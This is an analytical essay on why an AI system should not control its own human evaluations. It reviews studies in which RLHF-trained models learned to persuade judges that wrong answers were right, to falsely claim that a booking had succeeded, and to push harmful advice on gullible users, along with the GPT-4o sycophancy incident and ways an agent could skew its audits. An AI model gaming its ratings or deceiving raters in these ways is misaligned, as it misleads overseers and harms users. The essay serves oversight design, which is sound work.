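Coordinated users are not the only ones who can gain from skewed ratings. A system that learns from its ratings, or whose operator quotes them to customers, can benefit from good ratings that its work doesn't deserve. The case against letting such a system arrange its own assessment runs as follows:

1. Ratings shape the system's training, or its operator's reports about it.
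2. The system controls part of what produces the ratings: which outputs people see, the wording of the question, the evidence, the choice of workers and the timing.
3. People make predictable mistakes when they rate AI outputs.
4. Ratings can therefore rise while the outputs stay the same or get worse.

This argument doesn't require an intention to cheat. Training on ratings makes a model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high rating, which can include a way of avoiding low ones, as with Composer's invalid tool calls. Even if nobody trains the model on its ratings, people can create the same pressure by choosing between versions of a system. An operator who tries five query rules and keeps the one with the best ratings may have kept the one that avoids difficult articles. A rule that a developer writes in advance, and that nobody adjusts after seeing the results, is subject to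 little of this pressure. The argument is therefore much stronger against agents and trained models than against fixed programs.

### How far the arrangements can move a score

Suppose 200 of the summary service's 10,000 daily summaries contain serious errors, with 110 of them among the 1,000 low-confidence summaries and 90 among the other 9,000. Workers who see the whole article catch 90% of these errors and never flag a sound summary, so a fair audit would give an error rate of about 1.8%, close to the true rate of 2%. The table shows the error rates that other arrangements would give for the same summaries.

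| Arrangement | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| Random sample, whole article | 1.8% |
| Ask only about high-confidence summaries | 0.9% |
| Show only selected passages, so that workers catch half the errors | 1.0% |
| Use lenient workers, who catch 60% of errors | 1.2% |
| Judge 100 random summaries a day and report the best of five days | 0.5% on average |

These effects add up. Asking only about high-confidence summaries and showing only selected passages would together bring the reported rate down to 0.5%. Each arrangement also has an innocent explanation, since short extracts take less time to read and lenient workers may also be fast. An agent told to save money could well adopt several of these arrangements, and its operator might see nothing wrong in its records.

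Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, the site for comparing models' answers, let a few AI companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. This is similar to the practice in the last row of the table. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Every score includes some luck, so the best of many scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

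Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one is genuine. Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because some of them had entered their own models on the site, and they give inconsistent figures for the size of the effect in their simulations. Neither problem affects the experiment with identical copies. People, not an AI system, made these choices, but an agent would inflate its score in the same way if it could post as many batches of questions as its budget allowed and report whichever it chose.

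### Mistakes that lean in one direction

Random mistakes by raters mostly cancel out, so the argument depends on mistakes that favour some outputs over others. There is good evidence of those. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two sets of human ratings was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a requester can change the result by choosing who answers, though it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right, since harm is partly a matter of opinion.

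People also tend to reward agreement. As a result, models learn to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions, including unsafe or unethical ones, more often than people did.

Training can amplify a bias of this kind, but doesn't always. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the bias grows when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. For example, if 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do, training towards high scores will make such endorsements more common. An operator could check for this before training by having experts read the answers that the reward model scores highest.

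### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF could teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers were right. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could measure human approval and correctness separately.

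The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests of their own.

The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and ten students who knew how to program. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

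| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from rated arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. In one case, the judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are only two answers to choose from. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they weren't being lazy.

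Training had made the models better at persuading the judges. On the reading task, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the judges' own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, down from 58.3% before training.

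To find the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the known answers. Those models did improve, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from rewarding what looked right, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. More time would surely have helped, because people without a time limit had established the right answers. But conditions at the summary service are similar, with workers given about two minutes for a short article. The judges also failed even though the models controlled nothing except their own answers. The researchers drew the questions at random, fixed the wording and hired the judges.

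A year later, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers. In a test set about buying products, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

### Singling out the people who are easiest to please

A model that knows who will rate it can mislead that person about things they can't check. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and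 it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users told the assistant about a harmful temptation, such as a wish to take drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning these users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them to give in. The assistant learned to encourage the gameable users and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. The gameable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the effect remained when the researchers distinguished the two groups in other ways.

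A fault like this is hard to find by sampling, since a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed no change in the trained models.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

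The experiment used only simulated users, who sometimes behaved oddly. It shows what a system can find through training when such users exist, but not how common they are. In the summary service, a system that can see each worker's record in their profile and choose who answers has the information it would need to send its doubtful summaries to the workers most likely to pass them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

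A version of this problem soon reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The tests before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good ratings, and it released the update.

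This is a company's account of its own mistake, and the effect of the ratings can't be separated from that of the other changes. But it still supports the argument, because the same kind of approval was used as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked, which made the trial unlikely to reveal the fault. The few people who judged the model in another way noticed something off, and OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were good.

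### Giving a persuader room to write

If a system can explain its work to the people who judge it, its skill at persuasion matters too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports a study in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British political issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary people did.

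In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave about 7 pence more than a control group after talking to professional fundraisers, and about 21 pence more after talking to an AI system.

The advantage came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accuracy mattered much less, as whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

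These systems had instructions to persuade, and none was trying to win a better rating for its own work. The results therefore show that the systems could persuade people, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary summarising model would do so. They are still a strong reason not to let a system chat with its judges or attach a defence of its output. On the Millbrook page, the system writes only the 50-word summary.

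### Taking the arrangements away from the system

An outside party can take over most of these choices, starting with which summaries people will judge. It should pick them only after the service has handed over all 10,000 of the day's finished summaries. If the service knew in advance which ones people would judge, it could write several drafts of those and only one of each of the others.

Paul Christiano, who led the early RLHF work on simulated robots and Atari games, proposed a more ambitious use of random checks in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital. Each time a system needs approval for a decision, there is a very small chance, such as 0.001%, that it consults a person. Whether or not it does, it predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. The person's answers are used to train and test the predictions. The system doesn't wait for an answer, so the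 person can take hours over it.

If the summary service asked people to judge 0.001% of its summaries, it would get one judgment every ten days, which is far too few to train a reward model. Christiano expected weaker systems to need to consult people more often. The service has the resources to have people judge 1% of its summaries.

In a second essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains why the draw has to be unpredictable and come after the system has acted. A person might then judge any decision, so the judged decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest. A model that behaves well on the judged decisions must also behave well on the others.

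This reasoning deals with a system that behaves well only when someone is watching. It helps less when that person judges wrongly. A system that perfectly predicts a hurried worker's verdict will publish every error the worker would have missed. Christiano answered that people judge so few decisions that they can spend much longer on each one. He also acknowledged that the system has to "go along with" any form of oversight, and an agent that controls the payments or the connection to the workers could interfere with the answers even if the draw was perfectly random.

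*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) addresses that kind of interference. The agent picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corrupted rating goes to the other action, so the corruption doesn't make training favour the action that caused it. The summary service could publish one draft and have people judge another. This wouldn't help against a persuasive summary, because the persuasion is in the text that people judge.

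If only the operator can change the question template, the system can't soften the wording or choose the evidence raters see. The template should also set raters' pay and require that they see the full article. But a fixed question can miss a new kind of fault. When the operator changes the question, raters should judge some summaries under both versions for a while, so that the effect of the new wording isn't mistaken for a change in quality.

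Blinding has to work in both directions. Workers shouldn't know which version of the model wrote a summary, and the system shouldn't know which worker will read it. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. The exception is a rater who reveals something about themselves by talking to the model.

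Using a separate pool of workers for the audit prevents the system from learning its auditors' habits, but tricks that work on people in general will also work on the auditors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one reward model was trained on judgments from Chatbot Arena users, and the language model trained with it still misled readers hired through Upwork. Auditors need some advantage over the workers who supply the training data, such as more time, relevant expertise or better access to sources.

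*RLHS* (2025) presents a training method that shows people a simulated outcome of an AI's answer before they rate it. When people instead rate an answer by how they expect things to turn out, the answer itself can shape that expectation. For example, a traveller who wrongly believes that a ticket is booked gives a good rating today and a bad one at the airport. The paper proves that this kind of hindsight generally reduces the gap between what people reward and what serves them. OpenAI likewise said in its first statement about GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

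For the summary service, real consequences are easier to use than simulated ones. Councillor Reeve may complain the next morning, and newspapers publish corrections. An auditor could take a random sample of week-old summaries and give the workers any complaints and corrections along with the article. Most errors never produce a complaint, though, so this can supplement the ordinary audit but not replace it. It is also too slow to stop a bad update on its first day.

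Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data in training rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A service that trained on its audit sample would similarly risk raising its audit score without improving much elsewhere, which is a reason to keep audit data out of training.

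If the operator uses the audit to choose between versions of a model, the winner's measured error rate can be too low, even if nobody trains on the audit. Suppose the operator tries ten versions that all have a true error rate of 2%, and audits each on 400 summaries. The best will show a rate of about 1% by luck. The operator should record every version it tests, and check the winner on a fresh sample before quoting a figure.

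### What is lost if the system may not ask

The simplest safeguard would be to forbid the system from requesting any judgements and leave everything to the auditor. That would make errors harder to find, because checks guided by even rough risk scores find far more of them than random checks do.

The system also has information that an auditor would find hard to recover. While writing a summary, it may detect that the article broke off in the middle, that two passages gave different figures, or that its drafts differed on who was speaking. An auditor who samples the output later sees only a fluent summary. Having someone check the summary before publication can also keep errors from reaching readers, whereas an audit after publication only counts them.

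This is a strong case for letting the system point out its doubtful outputs, but it gives no reason to let the system choose the workers, write the question or calculate its own error rate. The system's estimates of its own reliability will also miss some errors, as any confidence score does, so they can't be the only guide.

### Dividing the day's answers

The service can keep both benefits by splitting its 300 daily answers between two sets of 50 summaries, with three workers judging each summary. The system chooses one set before publication, and an outside party draws the other at random afterwards. The table uses assumed error rates of 20% for the riskiest summaries and 2% for the whole output, and for simplicity it counts the workers' verdicts as correct.

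| Who chooses the 100 summaries | Errors found per day | Margin of error on a month's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 20 | No valid estimate |
| The outside party | 2 | 0.5 points |
| Half each | 11 | 0.7 points |

Splitting the budget misses nearly half of the errors that would otherwise be found, but it gives the operator an error rate from an assessment the system had no part in arranging. An accurate model judge, with the statistical correction for its mistakes, could narrow the margin further.

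The two halves need different rules. In its own half, the system can pick any summary and flag a doubtful sentence, and the program can choose among questions the operator has approved, such as "Who said these words?". The operator uses the answers for corrections and training but never counts them towards the reported error rate, so the system has nothing to gain by asking about easy summaries or to lose by exposing its mistakes. The operator shouldn't reward the system for exposing mistakes, since a model could earn that reward by writing faulty summaries and then reporting them.

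In the random half, the outside party hires the workers, holds the question template and publishes every result, including those from bad months. If the outside party finds an error, it tells the service so that someone can correct the summary, but the operator keeps the case out of training.

The random half also regularly checks the system's low error estimates, which is necessary if the system is overconfident. In a month it covers about 1,350 summaries that the system rated as safe, and the errors among them show where the system fails to predict its own mistakes.

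Neither half would detect the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Suppose a round of training makes errors more convincing, so that workers catch 60% of them instead of 90%. The audit's figure would fall from 1.8% to 1.2%, and the operator would announce that the service makes a third fewer mistakes, although the true error rate had stayed at 2%. To detect this, someone has to reread summaries that the workers passed, with more time and better sources than the workers had.

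The system's risk scores are useful here too. Errors are so rare in the whole output that an expert who reread 100 approved summaries at random would probably find one at most. An expert who instead reread 100 approved summaries from among the risky ones would find about two errors if the workers were still catching 90% of errors, and about nine if they were catching 60%. This check is small enough to repeat after each round of training, and the operator should do it before reporting any improvement.

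## The people who are asked, and who is responsible for the request

All of these checks rely on workers who may never deal with a person at the service. A human requester can notice that the pay is too low, the material is upsetting or a worker has a fair complaint, but a program detects these problems only if its operator has built it to do so.

### What changes when software is the requester

Software that sets pay can search for the lowest price that workers will accept. AutoMan, for example, raises its offer only when nobody takes the task. If the 50-cent Millbrook task takes workers three minutes instead of two, they earn $10 an hour instead of $15. To restore the rate, the service would have to pay 75 cents, and its $150 a day would then buy 200 answers instead of 300. An agent told to collect as many judgements as possible therefore has no reason to check how long each one takes.

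Unpaid waiting lowers earnings further. Workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told researchers that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Someone who waited that long between tasks paying $15 an hour would earn $7.50 to $10.50 an hour. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes similar gaps in online micro-tasks, where one company pays only for tasks completed accurately.

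Workers may earn nothing for rejected work. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* forbids requesters to reject work without good cause, but the company takes no responsibility for settling disputes. If software rejects a correct answer because other workers outvoted it, the worker who gave it might be able to complain only to that software. KlawWorker, a small platform whose clients are AI agents, lets workers ask its staff to review an agent's rejection, and the staff's decision is final.

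Workers may also be the first people to see disturbing material. A news service summarises reports of murder and war, and its query rule may select these reports more often because mistakes in them do the most harm. If workers checked every summary that accuses someone of a crime, most of the day's answers would concern crime reports. Amazon Mechanical Turk says it does not control the safety of tasks, and it does not screen requesters, so the news service would have to put a warning in the title, limit how many such tasks one person does, and let workers stop partway without losing pay or harming their record.

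Consent depends on knowing what the answers are for. Someone who is happy to check news summaries may not want to train a model that will later do the checking. The people on Yahoo! Answers who corrected NELL's beliefs never had that choice.

### RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, on 1 February 2026. An agent can search profiles and message someone directly, or post a task, called a bounty, and choose among the applicants. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that the first tasks included $100 for holding up a sign and $5 for photographs of things an AI might find puzzling, and described the site as probably a gimmick.

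People signed up to RentAHuman far faster than work arrived. A few days after the launch, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's own figures of 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents. In March, Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, counted more than 590,000 workers but only 11,300 bounties. Tani reported more than 5,500 completed jobs, fewer than one for every hundred registered workers.

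Even the figure of 11,300 may exaggerate the number of separate tasks. In February the homepage showed 12,049 bounties, but Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public postings. Some were for hundreds of workers, and together they offered exactly 12,049 places.

By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles but didn't list the number of completed jobs. A profile shows only that someone signed up, sometimes out of curiosity. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his time for $5 an hour and heard from no agents, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for work, but after two days he had earned nothing. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he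 hesitated.

Customers can now use the site to have people compare designs, test software and collect data, as well as run errands. A design comparison is a request for judgement if an agent made the designs and uses the answers to choose between them or improve them. The summary service could use a design comparison to find out which of two layouts is easier to read, but having people check a summary against an article would need the quality controls described earlier.

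An agent can open an account with just a name and an email address, without a human operator, according to the documentation for RentAHuman's MCP server reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*. It can also use a pairing code to link itself to an operator. When an agent hires a particular person, most customers pay into escrow, so the platform holds the money until the work is done. If the requester then does nothing, the platform pays the worker automatically; in the documentation's example, this happens two days after the deadline. This protects workers from an agent that stops responding. A dissatisfied agent can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

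### What 303 postings showed

Mehta and Deshkumar collected every posting publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Each had an identifier showing how it had reached the site. People had posted 204 through the web page. The other 99 (32.7%) had come through programmatic channels, 47 through MCP and 52 through the site's programming interface.

A person can write a task and post it with a short script, or approve each call that an agent makes, so a programmatic posting need not come from an autonomous agent. Conversely, an agent that operates a web browser appears in the data as a person. The 32.7% is therefore a minimum for automated posting, but the share that agents decided on by themselves could be higher or lower. Mehta and Deshkumar also found bursts of posting, including one account that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. These bursts are good evidence of automation,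 but a script run by a person could also produce them.

Workers had almost no way to tell whether a requester was human. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters "human", including all 99 that had used a programmatic channel. One MCP account had posted under three names.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted harmful postings into six classes: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social-media manipulation, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. Some classifications are debatable. Seven postings asked workers to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the result to a program. The researchers counted these as reconnaissance, but an agent checking its own claim about the library would post the same request. A worker sees only the instruction and can't tell what the request is for.

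The researchers also wrote seven simple rules for screening postings, based on signs such as requests to move the conversation off the site. The rules flagged 52 postings, or 17.2%, with one false positive, so basic screening could have caught crude abuse that the site had left up. This result doesn't show how well the rules would work on new postings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these ones and counted two more postings as harmful after the rules had flagged them. People could also reword their requests to avoid the rules.

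One rule, which picked out tasks with many places and a low price, accounted for 35 of the flags. Ordinary requests for judgement often have both features. A platform that adopted the rule might block the summary service's 50-cent tasks, so it would need a way to approve legitimate requesters.

The study has other weaknesses. It covers about two weeks, and 57.1% of the postings date from the first few days after launch, when many people were experimenting. The six classes contain only 35 postings, although the researchers counted 51 flagged postings as harmful. They report a kappa of 0.86 for agreement on which postings were harmful, but with 24 disagreements over 303 postings, kappa could be at most about 0.84 and was probably nearer 0.7. That is still fairly good agreement, so the abuse clearly exists, though its exact share of the postings is uncertain.

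One of the researchers also applied for a task to follow an Instagram page. He followed it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this is common, because 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no worker recorded as hired. But some of those requesters may have closed a task without hiring anyone.

### Users' data in a request

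The summary service has so far sent out published news. If it also summarised customers' letters or medical reports, every request for judgement would show a private document to strangers. Amazon Mechanical Turk may keep the content of tasks and use it to improve machine-learning products. A worker could also copy the document, and the worker may not be the person who registered the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI-training work, in which the account's owner and the person who does the tasks split the pay.

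Removing names is of limited help because it can hide errors. The Millbrook error concerns who said what, so a worker who saw only blanks could not find it. The service could instead replace each name with the same invented one in the article and the summary. But a reader may still recognise a person with a rare illness or an unusual job, and the replacement hides any error in the names.

If private documents never go to workers, or customers can refuse to have theirs checked, the audit can't estimate the error rate for summaries of those documents. The service could have a small vetted staff, bound by confidentiality, judge a random sample of private summaries, and could report the error rate for these summaries separately. In the EU, data-protection law would also require the service to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share only what the check needs.

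Workers' private data is also at risk. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have taken data from the gig platform Paidwork. The data later posted online contained more than 23 million email addresses, along with bank details and workers' payment histories, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Paidwork Data Breach*. A system that requests judgments needs a record of each worker's accuracy but seldom needs the worker's identity.

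### Who answers for what an agent asks

Suppose an agent running the summary service sends a customer's confidential report to three workers, and one of them publishes it. The operator never saw the request. Nobody can sue the agent, because an AI agent has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, points out that the agent's contract with a worker therefore has to belong to someone else. The table gives the arguments for and against holding each of the other parties responsible.

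| Party | Its part | Reason to hold it responsible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gave the agent its goal, the documents and the money | Could have limited what the agent could send | May not have foreseen this request |
| Developer | Built the model and its safeguards | Can fix the fault for every operator | Cannot predict each action |
| Platform | Carried the request and the payment | Can screen requests from all its customers | May see only a harmless-looking task |
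| Worker | Published the report | Chose to do it | None here, but workers often can't see a task's purpose |

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls the general problem a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers could not foresee. Krook considers crimes that an AI agent divides among hired people, none of whom needs to know the plan. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, but the agent has none in law, the workers may believe their tasks are innocent, and the operator may have asked for something legal.

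Krook proposes strict liability (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) for both operators and workers where a risk is common knowledge. Developers would also face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. The proposal is easier to defend for operators than for workers. An operator can restrict the agent's tools and read its records, but a worker paid 50 cents can't investigate the purpose of a task, and the posting may hide it. Basing a worker's liability on what they actually knew seems fairer.

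The gap is narrower for ordinary disputes over pay or privacy. Amazon Mechanical Turk makes account holders responsible for anything done under their account, so an operator whose agent posts there can't easily blame the agent. An agent that registers itself on RentAHuman is harder to trace to a person, although someone still has to supply the money. If the account holder were the first to answer to workers and customers, with a right to recover the cost from a developer or platform at fault, workers wouldn't have to find out which part of the system failed.

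### The law in December 2026

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, set their pay and dismiss them, and that the practice has spread to translation and care work. In response, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Some other countries have rules that cover parts of the directive, but elsewhere workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law.

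The EU Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, regardless of the contract, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people. Workers can contest important automated decisions and ask for a person to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

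These duties fall on platforms, not on the customers who post tasks. The summary service might have them too if it recruited and managed its own workers through an app. Its quality controls would then count as evidence that it controlled the workers, since it would set the question and the time limit, score each worker and block those who did badly. JURIST argues that the more exactly software specifies a job, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. But courts have disagreed even about whether drivers are employees, and someone who does a few two-minute tasks for many requesters would probably have a weak claim against any one of them.

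Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An agent that negotiates with a worker by message seems clearly covered, but a fixed form with a question and three boxes may not count as direct interaction. The duty also falls on the provider of the AI system, so it may not apply to a marketplace that labels an agent "human".

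Research-ethics review covers even less of this work. The main American rules apply to federally supported research and define a human subject as someone about whom a researcher obtains information. They usually don't cover a company checking its own summaries, but they would probably cover a university studying how workers' political views affect their ratings, because it would collect information about the workers themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar had no ethics review because they worked without an institution. An agent running the same kind of study for a private operator could avoid review for similar reasons, even if it experimented with workers' pay.

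### An opportunity or a loss of standing

RentAHuman's founders believe that AI will create more work for people, according to *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator. Tani told WIRED that people would love an AI boss because it wouldn't shout at them or play office politics. The case for this kind of work is strongest where local jobs are scarce, since people there could earn money from abroad one task at a time. JURIST's commentator, an Iranian lawyer, accepts that such a market could be useful, but when he signed up, he was told that the site's tasks were not available in his country. Many of the people who would gain most also lack a bank account that can receive foreign payments.

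The same company profile describes Liteplo's aim as "turning humans into API's endpoints", or addresses that a program can call. Critics object to this, and JURIST connects their objection to older ones about renting people. An American labour newspaper argued in 1848 that people keep their independence when they sell a product but sell themselves when they sell their labour. Some scholars of Islamic law have objected to putting the hire of a person in the same legal category as the lease of a house or an animal.

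Those objections apply to human employers too, and programs were buying one-cent answers on Mechanical Turk well over a decade before RentAHuman existed. With an AI requester, there may also be no one who can make an exception, explain the purpose of a task or admit a mistake. A worker who has fair pay, the freedom to refuse and a person to complain to is little worse off when a program writes the request. Without those things, a calm boss is not much of an advantage. The claim of opportunity also depends on there being paid work, and 5,500 jobs for 590,000 people is very little.

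### Safeguards and what they cost

No trial has compared the main safeguards with one another. They deal with different problems, so a requesting system needs several of them.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A named person or company behind each agent | Gives workers someone to complain to or sue | The named party may be hard to reach or have no money |
| A spending limit | Stops a faulty agent from posting without end | Harmful requests can be cheap |
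| Questions approved in advance | Blocks unsafe or misleading wording | The article inserted into the question may still be disturbing or private |
| Disclosure | Lets workers decide whether to take part | Workers who need the money may feel unable to refuse |
| Minimum pay | Stops software from bidding wages down | Unpaid waiting between tasks |
| Appeal to a person | Corrects unfair rejections and blocks | Workers may not bother over 50 cents |

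Sazabi, whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, already lets the account's owner make the connection read-only or turn off individual payment tools. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* also lists spending controls on the marketplace's wallets. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to label agents accurately, require a person's approval for risky postings and stop requesters from cancelling payment once people have applied. The Instagram experiment showed that a person can approve every question, but approving a few templates once takes much less work.

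The Millbrook page already tells workers that an AI system wrote the summary and posted the task. It should also name the company that runs the system, state whether the answers will train a model, and give the address of a person who handles complaints. These additions would take almost no effort. They could lead some workers to judge more leniently or more harshly, so the service should use the same wording for every version of its model.

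Appeals needn't cost much either. If the service rejected 2% of its 300 daily answers, it would save $3 a day, less than it would cost to have an editor review the rejections. It would do better to pay for every completed answer and reserve appeals for decisions to block a worker, which affect far more of that person's income.

Fair pay adds the most cost. If the task takes three minutes and the budget stays at $150 a day, the service can have about 66 summaries judged instead of 100. If it split them equally between the system's choices and the random audit, it would find about seven errors a day instead of 11, and the margin of error on the monthly error rate would widen from 0.7 to about 0.9 percentage points. Keeping all 300 answers would cost $225 a day.
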